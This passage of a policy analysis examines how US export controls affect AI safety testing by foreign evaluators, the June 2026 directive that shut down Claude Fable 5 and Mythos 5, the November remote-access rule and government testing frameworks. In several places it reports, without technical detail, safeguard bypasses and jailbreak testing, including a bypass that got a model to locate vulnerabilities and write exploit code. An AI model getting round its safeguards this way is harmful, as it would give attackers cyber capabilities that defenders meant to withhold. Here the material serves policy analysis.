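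The score must not show which answers were right. If she already had 20 candidate procedures from M and the laboratory told her which ones were right, she would learn which procedures work, so that list could be controlled information.

Licensing can also be too slow for testing. A first licence from either agency can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, while competitive pressure pushes developers to finish tests in weeks. Even if the test lasted the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests, the Brazilian evaluator's licence might arrive after it had ended. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named recipients. A laboratory could avoid much of the delay by applying before it had a model to test, but this helps permanent staff more than a specialist called in at short notice.

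### Controls on what evaluators do

The EAR also restricts some activities even when no one receives controlled information. Without authorisation, a US person may not provide a service that she knows "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world. For this rule, BIS counts anyone in the United States as a US person. The rule therefore applies to the Briton and the Brazilian in Maryland when they write prompts, although they count as foreign persons when they receive transcripts.

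An evaluator who gets a model to describe steps towards a weapon might worry that she has assisted in designing one. Bloomfield and colleagues think she hasn't, because testing a model to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. That seems right, but they want BIS to confirm it, since an evaluator who is wrong could go to prison. The rule against assisting in weapon design seems more likely to matter after the test. Even a bare score could be a problem if an evaluator gave it to someone she knew was choosing a model for a weapons programme.

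### Technology control plans

A laboratory with foreign staff can adopt a technology control plan, a set of procedures for keeping controlled information from people who aren't authorised to have it. Universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use such plans. Just Security recommends that an AI developer's plan include personnel screening, digital and physical security, training in export rules, regular audits, and full logs of how staff use internal models.

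In the toxin example, the laboratory could keep the 20 production questions and their transcripts in a separate encrypted folder. The Brazilian evaluator would work on the other 100 questions and receive the scores for all 120. A colleague who is allowed to see everything would check the written report before the evaluator received it.

The plan doesn't authorise any transfer, so if she were the team's best expert on production, she couldn't help with the part of the test that most needed her. A model's output is also harder to predict than the contents of a file. M might answer a question about symptoms with a paragraph on production, and she would have read it before anyone found it in the logs. The risk is greater with a helpful-only version.

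Developers face the same problem outside formal tests. Their employees, many of them foreign nationals, use unreleased models that may be more capable than the public versions and lack some of the safeguards. Just Security argues that control plans can substantially reduce the risk without excluding foreign nationals. This is plausible because other industries have long used such plans, but those industries mostly protect documents whose contents they already know.

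### What the Law Reform Institute found

A test by the Law Reform Institute suggests that these legal questions already arise in practice. Publicly available models from four American developers all produced probable ITAR technical data in response to straightforward questions, and the institute didn't try to get past their safeguards. Its expert had previously analysed for the State Department which export rules apply to particular items. Just Security expects that a determined adversary would get far more.

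The result is still hard to interpret. Each model produced such information in at least one category of defence article, which could mean one answer in a hundred or most of them. Just Security doesn't give the number of questions or explain how the expert established that the answers weren't already public. The ITAR doesn't cover information that is. Nobody built anything from the answers, so some may be plausible but useless designs, which might not be "required" for producing a defence article. The finding is also one expert's opinion, not a formal determination, which the State Department can issue on request.

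The institute had good reason to withhold the categories. It could still make the finding considerably more useful by publishing the number of questions and the method for checking public sources, which would reveal much less. It could also let a second American expert read the answers privately and say whether she agreed.

### Who is the exporter when a model answers?

When the laboratory emails a transcript to a colleague in London, it is clearly the exporter. It is less clear who the exporter is when a stranger abroad gets an answer from a public chatbot. The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of items out of the country. The ITAR uses the term without defining it.

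Just Security argues that the exporter is the company that developed and runs the model. The company decides who gets access and which safeguards to use, while the user is only the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

A developer could reply that it controls the system but neither writes nor sees each answer. It could also cite a provision in the EAR that seems to make the user partly responsible. Under that provision, any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person" requires the same authorisation as an export to that person. Someone in Brazil who deliberately extracts controlled information from a chatbot arguably causes a release to himself. The provision mentions passwords and similar means of access, so BIS may have written it with protected files in mind, and applying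 it to a chatbot may be a stretch. Even if it applies, the developer could still be responsible too.

Just Security's position seems stronger, but it is very difficult to comply with. Classifying a single piece of information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. A public chatbot can't reliably tell these users apart. Blocking every subject on the control lists would make it useless for much of engineering.

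Evaluators have an easier task because they know who their colleagues are. But when an outside team queries a developer's model, the developer may be exporting the answers to foreign members of the team, and the team may be exporting them again when it shares its transcripts. BIS's older opinions on cloud computing are relevant to whether the developer is exporting. The contract should specify who checks nationalities and who applies for licences.

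### Outside the United States

US controls still apply to American information when it is abroad. If the British evaluator takes a controlled transcript home and shows it to a Brazilian colleague in London, BIS treats this as a "deemed reexport" to Brazil. He also has to comply with British law, because following the EAR doesn't exempt anyone from another country's rules.

British controls can apply to the model as well as to its answers. Azman writes in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that whether an export needs a licence can depend on the AI system's technical performance, or on the exporter's knowledge or suspicion that someone could use its answers in a programme to make weapons of mass destruction. The first criterion resembles the general approach described in *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, a guide from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies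 arms control. Under that approach, control lists name military and dual-use items, which become subject to licensing when they meet particular technical specifications. Under the second criterion, a result showing that M could help make a weapon might affect whether its developer can send M abroad.

### Should safety tests have an exception?

Bloomfield and colleagues want the Commerce and State Departments to begin by issuing guidance. The guidance would explain which licences suit safety tests, guarantee response times for applications, and confirm that a good-faith test doesn't need a licence under the rule on assisting weapons programmes.

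Bloomfield and colleagues also propose a safe harbour, consisting of a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organisations could then test models with foreign specialists without applying for permission each time. The government might limit this to specialists from low-risk countries and require the organisations to screen staff, keep records and accept audits. The proposal focuses on biology, but they want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests too, since developers usually run these alongside biological ones.

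OpenAI has asked for something similar. In a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025, by their account, it listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It requested general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. These wouldn't obviously help an independent nonprofit testing the same models, whereas the proposed safe harbour could cover any approved organisation.

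There is fairly little evidence that export controls delay tests. Neither Bloomfield and colleagues nor Just Security cites a case in which a licence application delayed a test or the government penalised an evaluator. The two articles also aren't independent, because two of the Bloomfield paper's three authors work at the Law Reform Institute, which ran the test that Just Security describes. OpenAI's request shows that at least one developer considers the controls a burden, but OpenAI would also benefit from lighter rules.

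The problem may also be narrower than it first appears. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the need for foreign experts with the *Science* paper on DNA screening, whose authors worked at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All three countries belong to the Australia Group, so the EAR's allowance might have covered much of what such a team needed to share. The allowance's serious gaps are information with a military connection and access for experts from countries outside the group. A safe harbour limited to low-risk countries would help the British evaluator get information with a military connection, but it might not help the Brazilian evaluator at all.

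One argument against loosening the rules, which Bloomfield and colleagues make themselves, is that liability gives developers a reason to test. A company that is responsible for controlled information its public model gives to foreigners will want to find out before release what the model can produce. Testing could also work against a developer, since a bad result would show that it knew about the danger when it released the model. But refusing to test is poor protection, because BIS's definition of knowledge includes wilful avoidance of the facts.

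An exception for tests needn't weaken this incentive, because the developer would remain liable for what the model gives the public. It would weaken the incentive only if it were loose enough for a company to pass off ordinary use as testing, which is a good reason to require records and audits. Guidance on prompting seems worth issuing either way, because it would require little from the government and would remove the fear of prosecution for work that almost everyone wants done.

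When Just Security published its article, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. In April 2026, BIS's list of information outside the EAR still had no entry for AI safety tests, and in August the exclusions in the ITAR's definition of technical data had none either. A laboratory that is unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a classification, and ask the State Department whether the ITAR applies. It would do best to ask about the test items well before the model arrives, since the transcripts can be classified only after the test has run.

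## Does a foreign person's use of a hosted model count as an export?

Whether export rules cover a transcript depends on what it contains. But suppose a British evaluator in London uses an API to query a model hosted on its developer's computers in the United States. If that use alone counts as an export, the developer needs a licence before the evaluator sends a query, even if every answer is harmless.

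### The position before June 2026

BIS long held that remote use of software wasn't an export. According to a note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that put remote access to cloud software outside export rules, as long as the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's explanation that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Companies widely relied on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website in mid-2026.

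On this view, the developer exports nothing when M gives the British evaluator a recipe for bread. The developer couldn't rely on the opinions if M gave the evaluator a production method for a listed toxin, because the answer itself would transfer technology to him.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and the weights of certain AI models. Weights fit the ordinary idea of an export fairly well, since they are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. But as Mayer Brown points out, the rule didn't settle whether a model as such is "technology", and it didn't cover people who only send questions to one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU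 Remote Access* (2026).

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went only to the selected defenders in Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered it to them as an upgrade from Mythos Preview, the April model that completed UK AISI's network attack.

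Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and said that probably no developer can rule out such a technique.

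Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models". The requirement applied to every destination and to any "foreign person" anywhere, and expressly included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't say why the restriction was necessary.

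The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in it:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law on which the EAR rests, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- A provision of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

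Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as barring every "foreign national", including Anthropic's own employees. That description is probably a little too broad, because BIS's definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents and refugees. The order would still have barred engineers on temporary visas from a model they might have helped to build. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night and kept its other models available.

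Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June a second letter from Lutnick exempted more than 100 American companies and agencies, listed in an annex, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. Read literally, it meant that a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could again use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

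Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to a letter seen by Reuters and cited in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed, as conditions, to look for and deal with security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

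Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. So ending the licence requirement didn't immediately restore foreign users' earlier access.

### Why did the government act?

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government issued the directive after learning of Amazon's report.

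Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. In Anthropic's view, the technique had bypassed the block on some of these requests but not on anything dangerous.

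The government has published much less. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the stated reason was fear that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. It also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. An official also told Axios that the government's national-security apparatus might be hardened within a few weeks, which suggests that the controls were partly meant to gain time.

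Some reports cite concerns about China. Semafor writes that officials worried Mythos had gone to partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would use the bypass to reach Mythos, but warns that this relies on anonymous sources.

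Anthropic's comparison is useful evidence, and the government hasn't publicly answered it. But Anthropic chose the comparison and had a great deal of money at stake. Its account also changed a little. On 12 June it described a demonstration that identified a few known, minor vulnerabilities, and only the later post mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic measured what the bypass had released, but an official might reasonably worry more about what the bypass implied for the barrier between the public and Mythos 5's full abilities, since Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with that barrier in place.

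Anthropic repaired the safeguard by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It doesn't say how many attempts this figure is based on. Even if every attempt were blocked, a tester would need about 300 attempts to be confident that the rate is over 99%.

CAISI also tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The reported result is only those two words, with no numbers or method, and it comes from the company whose product CAISI tested. It is also odd, because if CAISI really judged the old safeguards to be that strong, the Commerce Department had shut down a model over a weakness that its own testers didn't think serious. CAISI may have meant only that the safeguards were strong compared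 with those on other models, which wouldn't rule out a dangerous gap.

### The case for treating access as an export

If a model is technology under the EAR, a foreign person who uses it arguably receives some of that technology in every session, even without getting the file. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996 and so can't have referred to systems like M.

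The argument from purpose is stronger. Export controls exist to keep certain capabilities away from adversaries, and someone who wants to break into a power company needs only a few days of access to M. A rule that stops him from downloading the weights but lets him query the model would miss most of the danger. Mayer Brown accepts that, given the reported abilities of Anthropic's models, the risk from foreign military-intelligence services had a factual basis.

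The view that access itself is an export differs from Just Security's argument that a developer exports controlled information when its model gives that information to a foreigner. Under Just Security's argument, giving a foreigner a toxin recipe is an export, but giving them a bread recipe isn't. If access itself is the export, the foreigner's use of the model counts in both cases.

### The case against

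The simplest objection is that the user doesn't receive the model. The British evaluator gets M's answers and learns almost nothing about how to build or copy M. The June letter also didn't identify any item that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use, so it is unclear why either model would be "technology" in the EAR's sense. Mayer Brown considers both treating a model as a controlled item and treating access to one as an export to be novel.

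The letter's legal grounds don't fill this gap very well. The power over emerging technologies lets the department decide that a new technology needs control, but doesn't obviously change what counts as exporting it. The military-intelligence provision concerns specific countries, yet the letter required a licence for a Canadian in Canada. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

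The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add "remote access" to the activities that the 2018 Act lets the department control, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that power. An unpassed bill is usually weak evidence of what existing law means, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. But the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate's version, has said that the 2018 Act doesn't explicitly address remote access. WilmerHale adds that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought the law needed changing.

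Under the current text of the law, the case against treating access as an export seems stronger. The case for it is mainly a good reason to change the law. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

### The bills and the lawsuit

The House and Senate bills share a name but would affect evaluators quite differently. The House bill would apply when a foreign person uses the internet or another network to access any item under the department's jurisdiction, if the Secretary determined that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It could therefore cover the British evaluator's queries if M counts as an item, but the bill doesn't specify whether a model does.

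The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is much narrower. It covers only items on the Commerce Department's control list, and only access from abroad by a "foreign person of concern", such as a company headquartered in one of certain named countries. The access must also go through a cloud infrastructure service, which rents out basic computing power. The bill lists renting chips to train a model that helps people make weapons as an example of a serious risk. Someone who types questions into a finished model is using software that another company runs, so the bill probably wouldn't cover them, even if they worked for a listed government. The power to control this access would expire after ten years.

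The House passed its bill by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had not yet become law. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A court might have settled what the existing law allows. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the federal government over the directive. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. Legion asked the court in Washington to set the directive aside and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its complaint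 argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, so no court ruled on it. Its lawyers' account, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, describes the suit as a challenge to a federal agency's power to shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. A short-lived directive is hard to test in court because the department can withdraw it before a judge decides and still issue another later.

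### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule on "remote access", which took effect on the 19th. The announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is about chips and servers, though its title might suggest that it covers the use of models. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

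The rule deals with companies that can't buy advanced American chips but can rent time on them in another country. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips lawfully may need permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer.

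The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence.

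BIS's November rule tightens control over the machines that run models. It also repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control list entry for model weights.

Neither law firm describes a provision that requires a licence to query a model. The closest is a duty to consider customers further down the chain. WilmerHale reads the rule as applying where an exporter knows that a data centre is serving an acceptable customer who may be training models for, or providing them to, an organisation in an embargoed country. This might affect a Singaporean company that rents 1,000 chips and uses them to run a chatbot for a Chinese firm. The rule would still control the supply of chips, and it wouldn't affect a British institute that queries a model running in Virginia.

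The rule could still affect testing elsewhere. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to five further countries, including Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. A Brazilian institute buying such chips to test open models on its own servers would need a licence for the hardware.

| What happens | Under the older BIS opinions | Under the June 2026 directive, while it lasted | Under the November 2026 rule |
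|---|---|---|---|
| A British evaluator queries a hosted model and gets a harmless answer | Not an export | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not covered |
| The answer contains controlled technology | May be an export, because technology reaches the user | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not covered, but the ordinary rules on technology still apply |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100 chips in Malaysia | Renting out computing power is not an export | Not covered | Licence needed for the chips |

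WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule, for much the same reason that Mayer Brown questioned the June letter. BIS had said that providing computing power was outside the EAR, and Congress hasn't changed the law since. The rule makes an exception to BIS's older opinions for certain chips but leaves open how they apply to models. It also gives BIS a new power to send "is informed" letters about specified items, so BIS will probably issue more orders to individual companies.

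### What a nationality test does to evaluators

The June directive interrupted testing that might have shown whether it was justified. UK AISI was evaluating the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. AISI was the outside tester that had reported progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. If the government was worried that someone might find one, the directive excluded an evaluator that was already looking and had good reason to report what it found.

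Britain asked for an exemption from the directive. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Washington put the chances at zero. The directive placed no new restrictions on an attacker with an American passport. Vetting is meant to establish whether someone is competent and well-intentioned, and nationality is weak evidence of either.

In practice nobody outside Anthropic could use the models, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A provider can easily verify an email address or a credit card, but neither shows citizenship. Many people also use a model through another company's product, so the developer sees only that company's account. If a provider had 100 million foreign users and its check wrongly let through one in a thousand, it would still give access to 100,000 people it had to keep out, and it would face civil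 liability even if it wasn't at fault. Turning the model off is therefore the only safe response to an order that takes effect at once.

Defenders therefore lost the models along with everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Some signatories' companies wanted the product back, and the signatories weren't in a good position to judge the government's secret evidence. But the loss they described was real, because a complete shutdown takes away the head start that early access gives defenders in Gans's model.

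The effects on foreign evaluators may have outlasted the order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving UK AISI access, according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Comparable American organisations got access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

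The June controls were no longer in force by then, and Anthropic hasn't publicly explained its decision. Some British officials suspected that the US government had requested it, but Minval Politika, which gives a fuller account of the same report, says nobody had confirmed this. It adds that AISI got early access to OpenAI's Astra that month, so there was no general ban on British testing. Still, a developer that has lost its main product overnight has a reason to be cautious about foreign access even when the law allows it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the administration's volatile approach undermines safety work around the world, and this kind of loss of trust would be one way it could do so.

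Developers can limit the damage from another such order. A small group of vetted evaluators is much easier to check than the public, so M's developer could record each evaluator's citizenship and residency when they sign the contract. If an order like June's arrived halfway through a test, the American evaluator could continue on a separate system while the public version was off. The contract could also specify who would finish the other evaluators' tasks and whether those evaluators could keep transcripts they had already received.

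The British evaluator would still have no access. The June exemption suggests a better arrangement for him, since it named organisations and covered all their employees, including foreign ones. The Commerce Department could issue a standing licence in the same form to UK AISI and other trusted institutes before the next emergency, so they could keep testing while the government decided what to do about the public version.

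## How do governments decide who tests a model and what is published?

Even when export law allows UK AISI to query an American model, someone must still decide whether it gets access, how early, and what it may publish. In the United States and Britain, these decisions depend mostly on voluntary arrangements with developers. The European Union and California have written rules for more of them.

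### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting other officials.

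Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, who get the model ahead of the public. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release. If M's developer gave the government access on 1 October and used the whole period, the partners would get M on 31 October and everyone else would get it later. The order doesn't set a length for the partners' head start, which is the defensive window in Gans's model.

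The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a toxin but couldn't hack would fall outside it. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and the agencies only had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.

The order contains very little about results. The agencies share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", without a definition of what is appropriate. The order has no provision on transcripts or on reports to Congress or the public. Its nondisclosure terms apply to the government's access, so they seem meant mainly to protect developers' secrets. A developer may apparently announce that the government has tested its model, but doesn't have to.

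The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The export directive that shut down Fable 5 ten days after the order gives this argument some force, because every developer now knows that the government can shut down its model if it displeases the government.

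### The confidential framework

An official confirmed to Axios that the agencies met their 1 August deadline. Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Several large technology companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the text, and Forlini (2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish it.

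Some of the framework's content leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Excluding open models is odd on security grounds, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. The reason may be that the best closed models have usually been more capable than the best open ones, but the gap has narrowed.

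The public still doesn't know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are (Fortune, 2026). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive".

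Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued at the start of September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records are useful for only a matter of weeks, because new models are already going through the review. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

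On 30 October it sent an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records with 60 pages in total, none of them released:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, from May
- 28 emails and letters to AI labs, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

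The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework.

The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, using an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. Yet *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) had described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified and the framework as merely unpublished. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson defends the secrecy by arguing that unclassified status doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Perhaps officials classified the document later, or only some passages are classified. But the government also claims that it can't separate out any part for release, which is a strong claim because the document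 is only seven pages long and the government had shown a draft to three companies. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found no court ruling on these grounds.

### CAISI stops publishing

Before the order, CAISI was the government's main tester of unreleased models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased, according to NIST's press release of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies could take part in the evaluations.

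CAISI published reports on only some of this work. In December 2024, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it released a joint report with UK AISI on their pre-launch tests of OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Where CAISI did not publish its results, readers lost this kind of comparison from a tester that doesn't sell models.

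In April the White House removed CAISI's new director four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the 5 May announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 11 May.

In the second week of June, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The article, which Hindustan Times carries as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing internally. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

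The agencies finished the framework by August, but the reports didn't resume. That month, Congress began asking why. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found on 8 November that the centre was still not publishing its research and had no permanent head. Some of its work reaches the public through partners. For example, Scale AI published scores from DualChem.

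By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Associated Press (AP) then cited two anonymous former officials as saying that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions. The two reports are consistent, but nobody has confirmed the arrangement on the record.

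Some people think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money, and it could use both. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's by Associated Press's estimate, or about a sixth by Transformer's. Transformer also reports that, days before the June shutdown, CAISI seems to have tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without much influence on the decision. The risk of closer ties is that CAISI's testers would answer to officials who want a particular result, and without published reports outsiders couldn't tell if a finding had changed.

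### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI can't compel developers to cooperate either, but it publishes more. Its posts on Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, gave the scores and the token budget but not the details of the tools.

Other findings reach the public through developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. Because the developer controls the wording, this is weaker disclosure than a report by AISI itself. AISI also answers to Parliament. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

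British officials had suspected that the US government was behind AISI's lack of access. According to a Politico report relayed by Mint, Cairncross's office had indeed asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. The official is unnamed but was defending the policy, which makes the report more believable. Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

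A request to test first can have the same effect as a ban, though it is milder. If the US government kept M for 30 days and AISI then took the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests, the developer would wait about eight weeks. A developer in a hurry would launch before AISI had finished or started. GPT-6 Astra went through the American review and AISI still tested it before release, so both can happen if the developer allows enough time.

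### The written rules in the EU and California

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, has legal powers to demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with the American order, under which outsiders can't see the criteria. RUSI adds that labs are reluctant to give the Office access because it is also their regulator.

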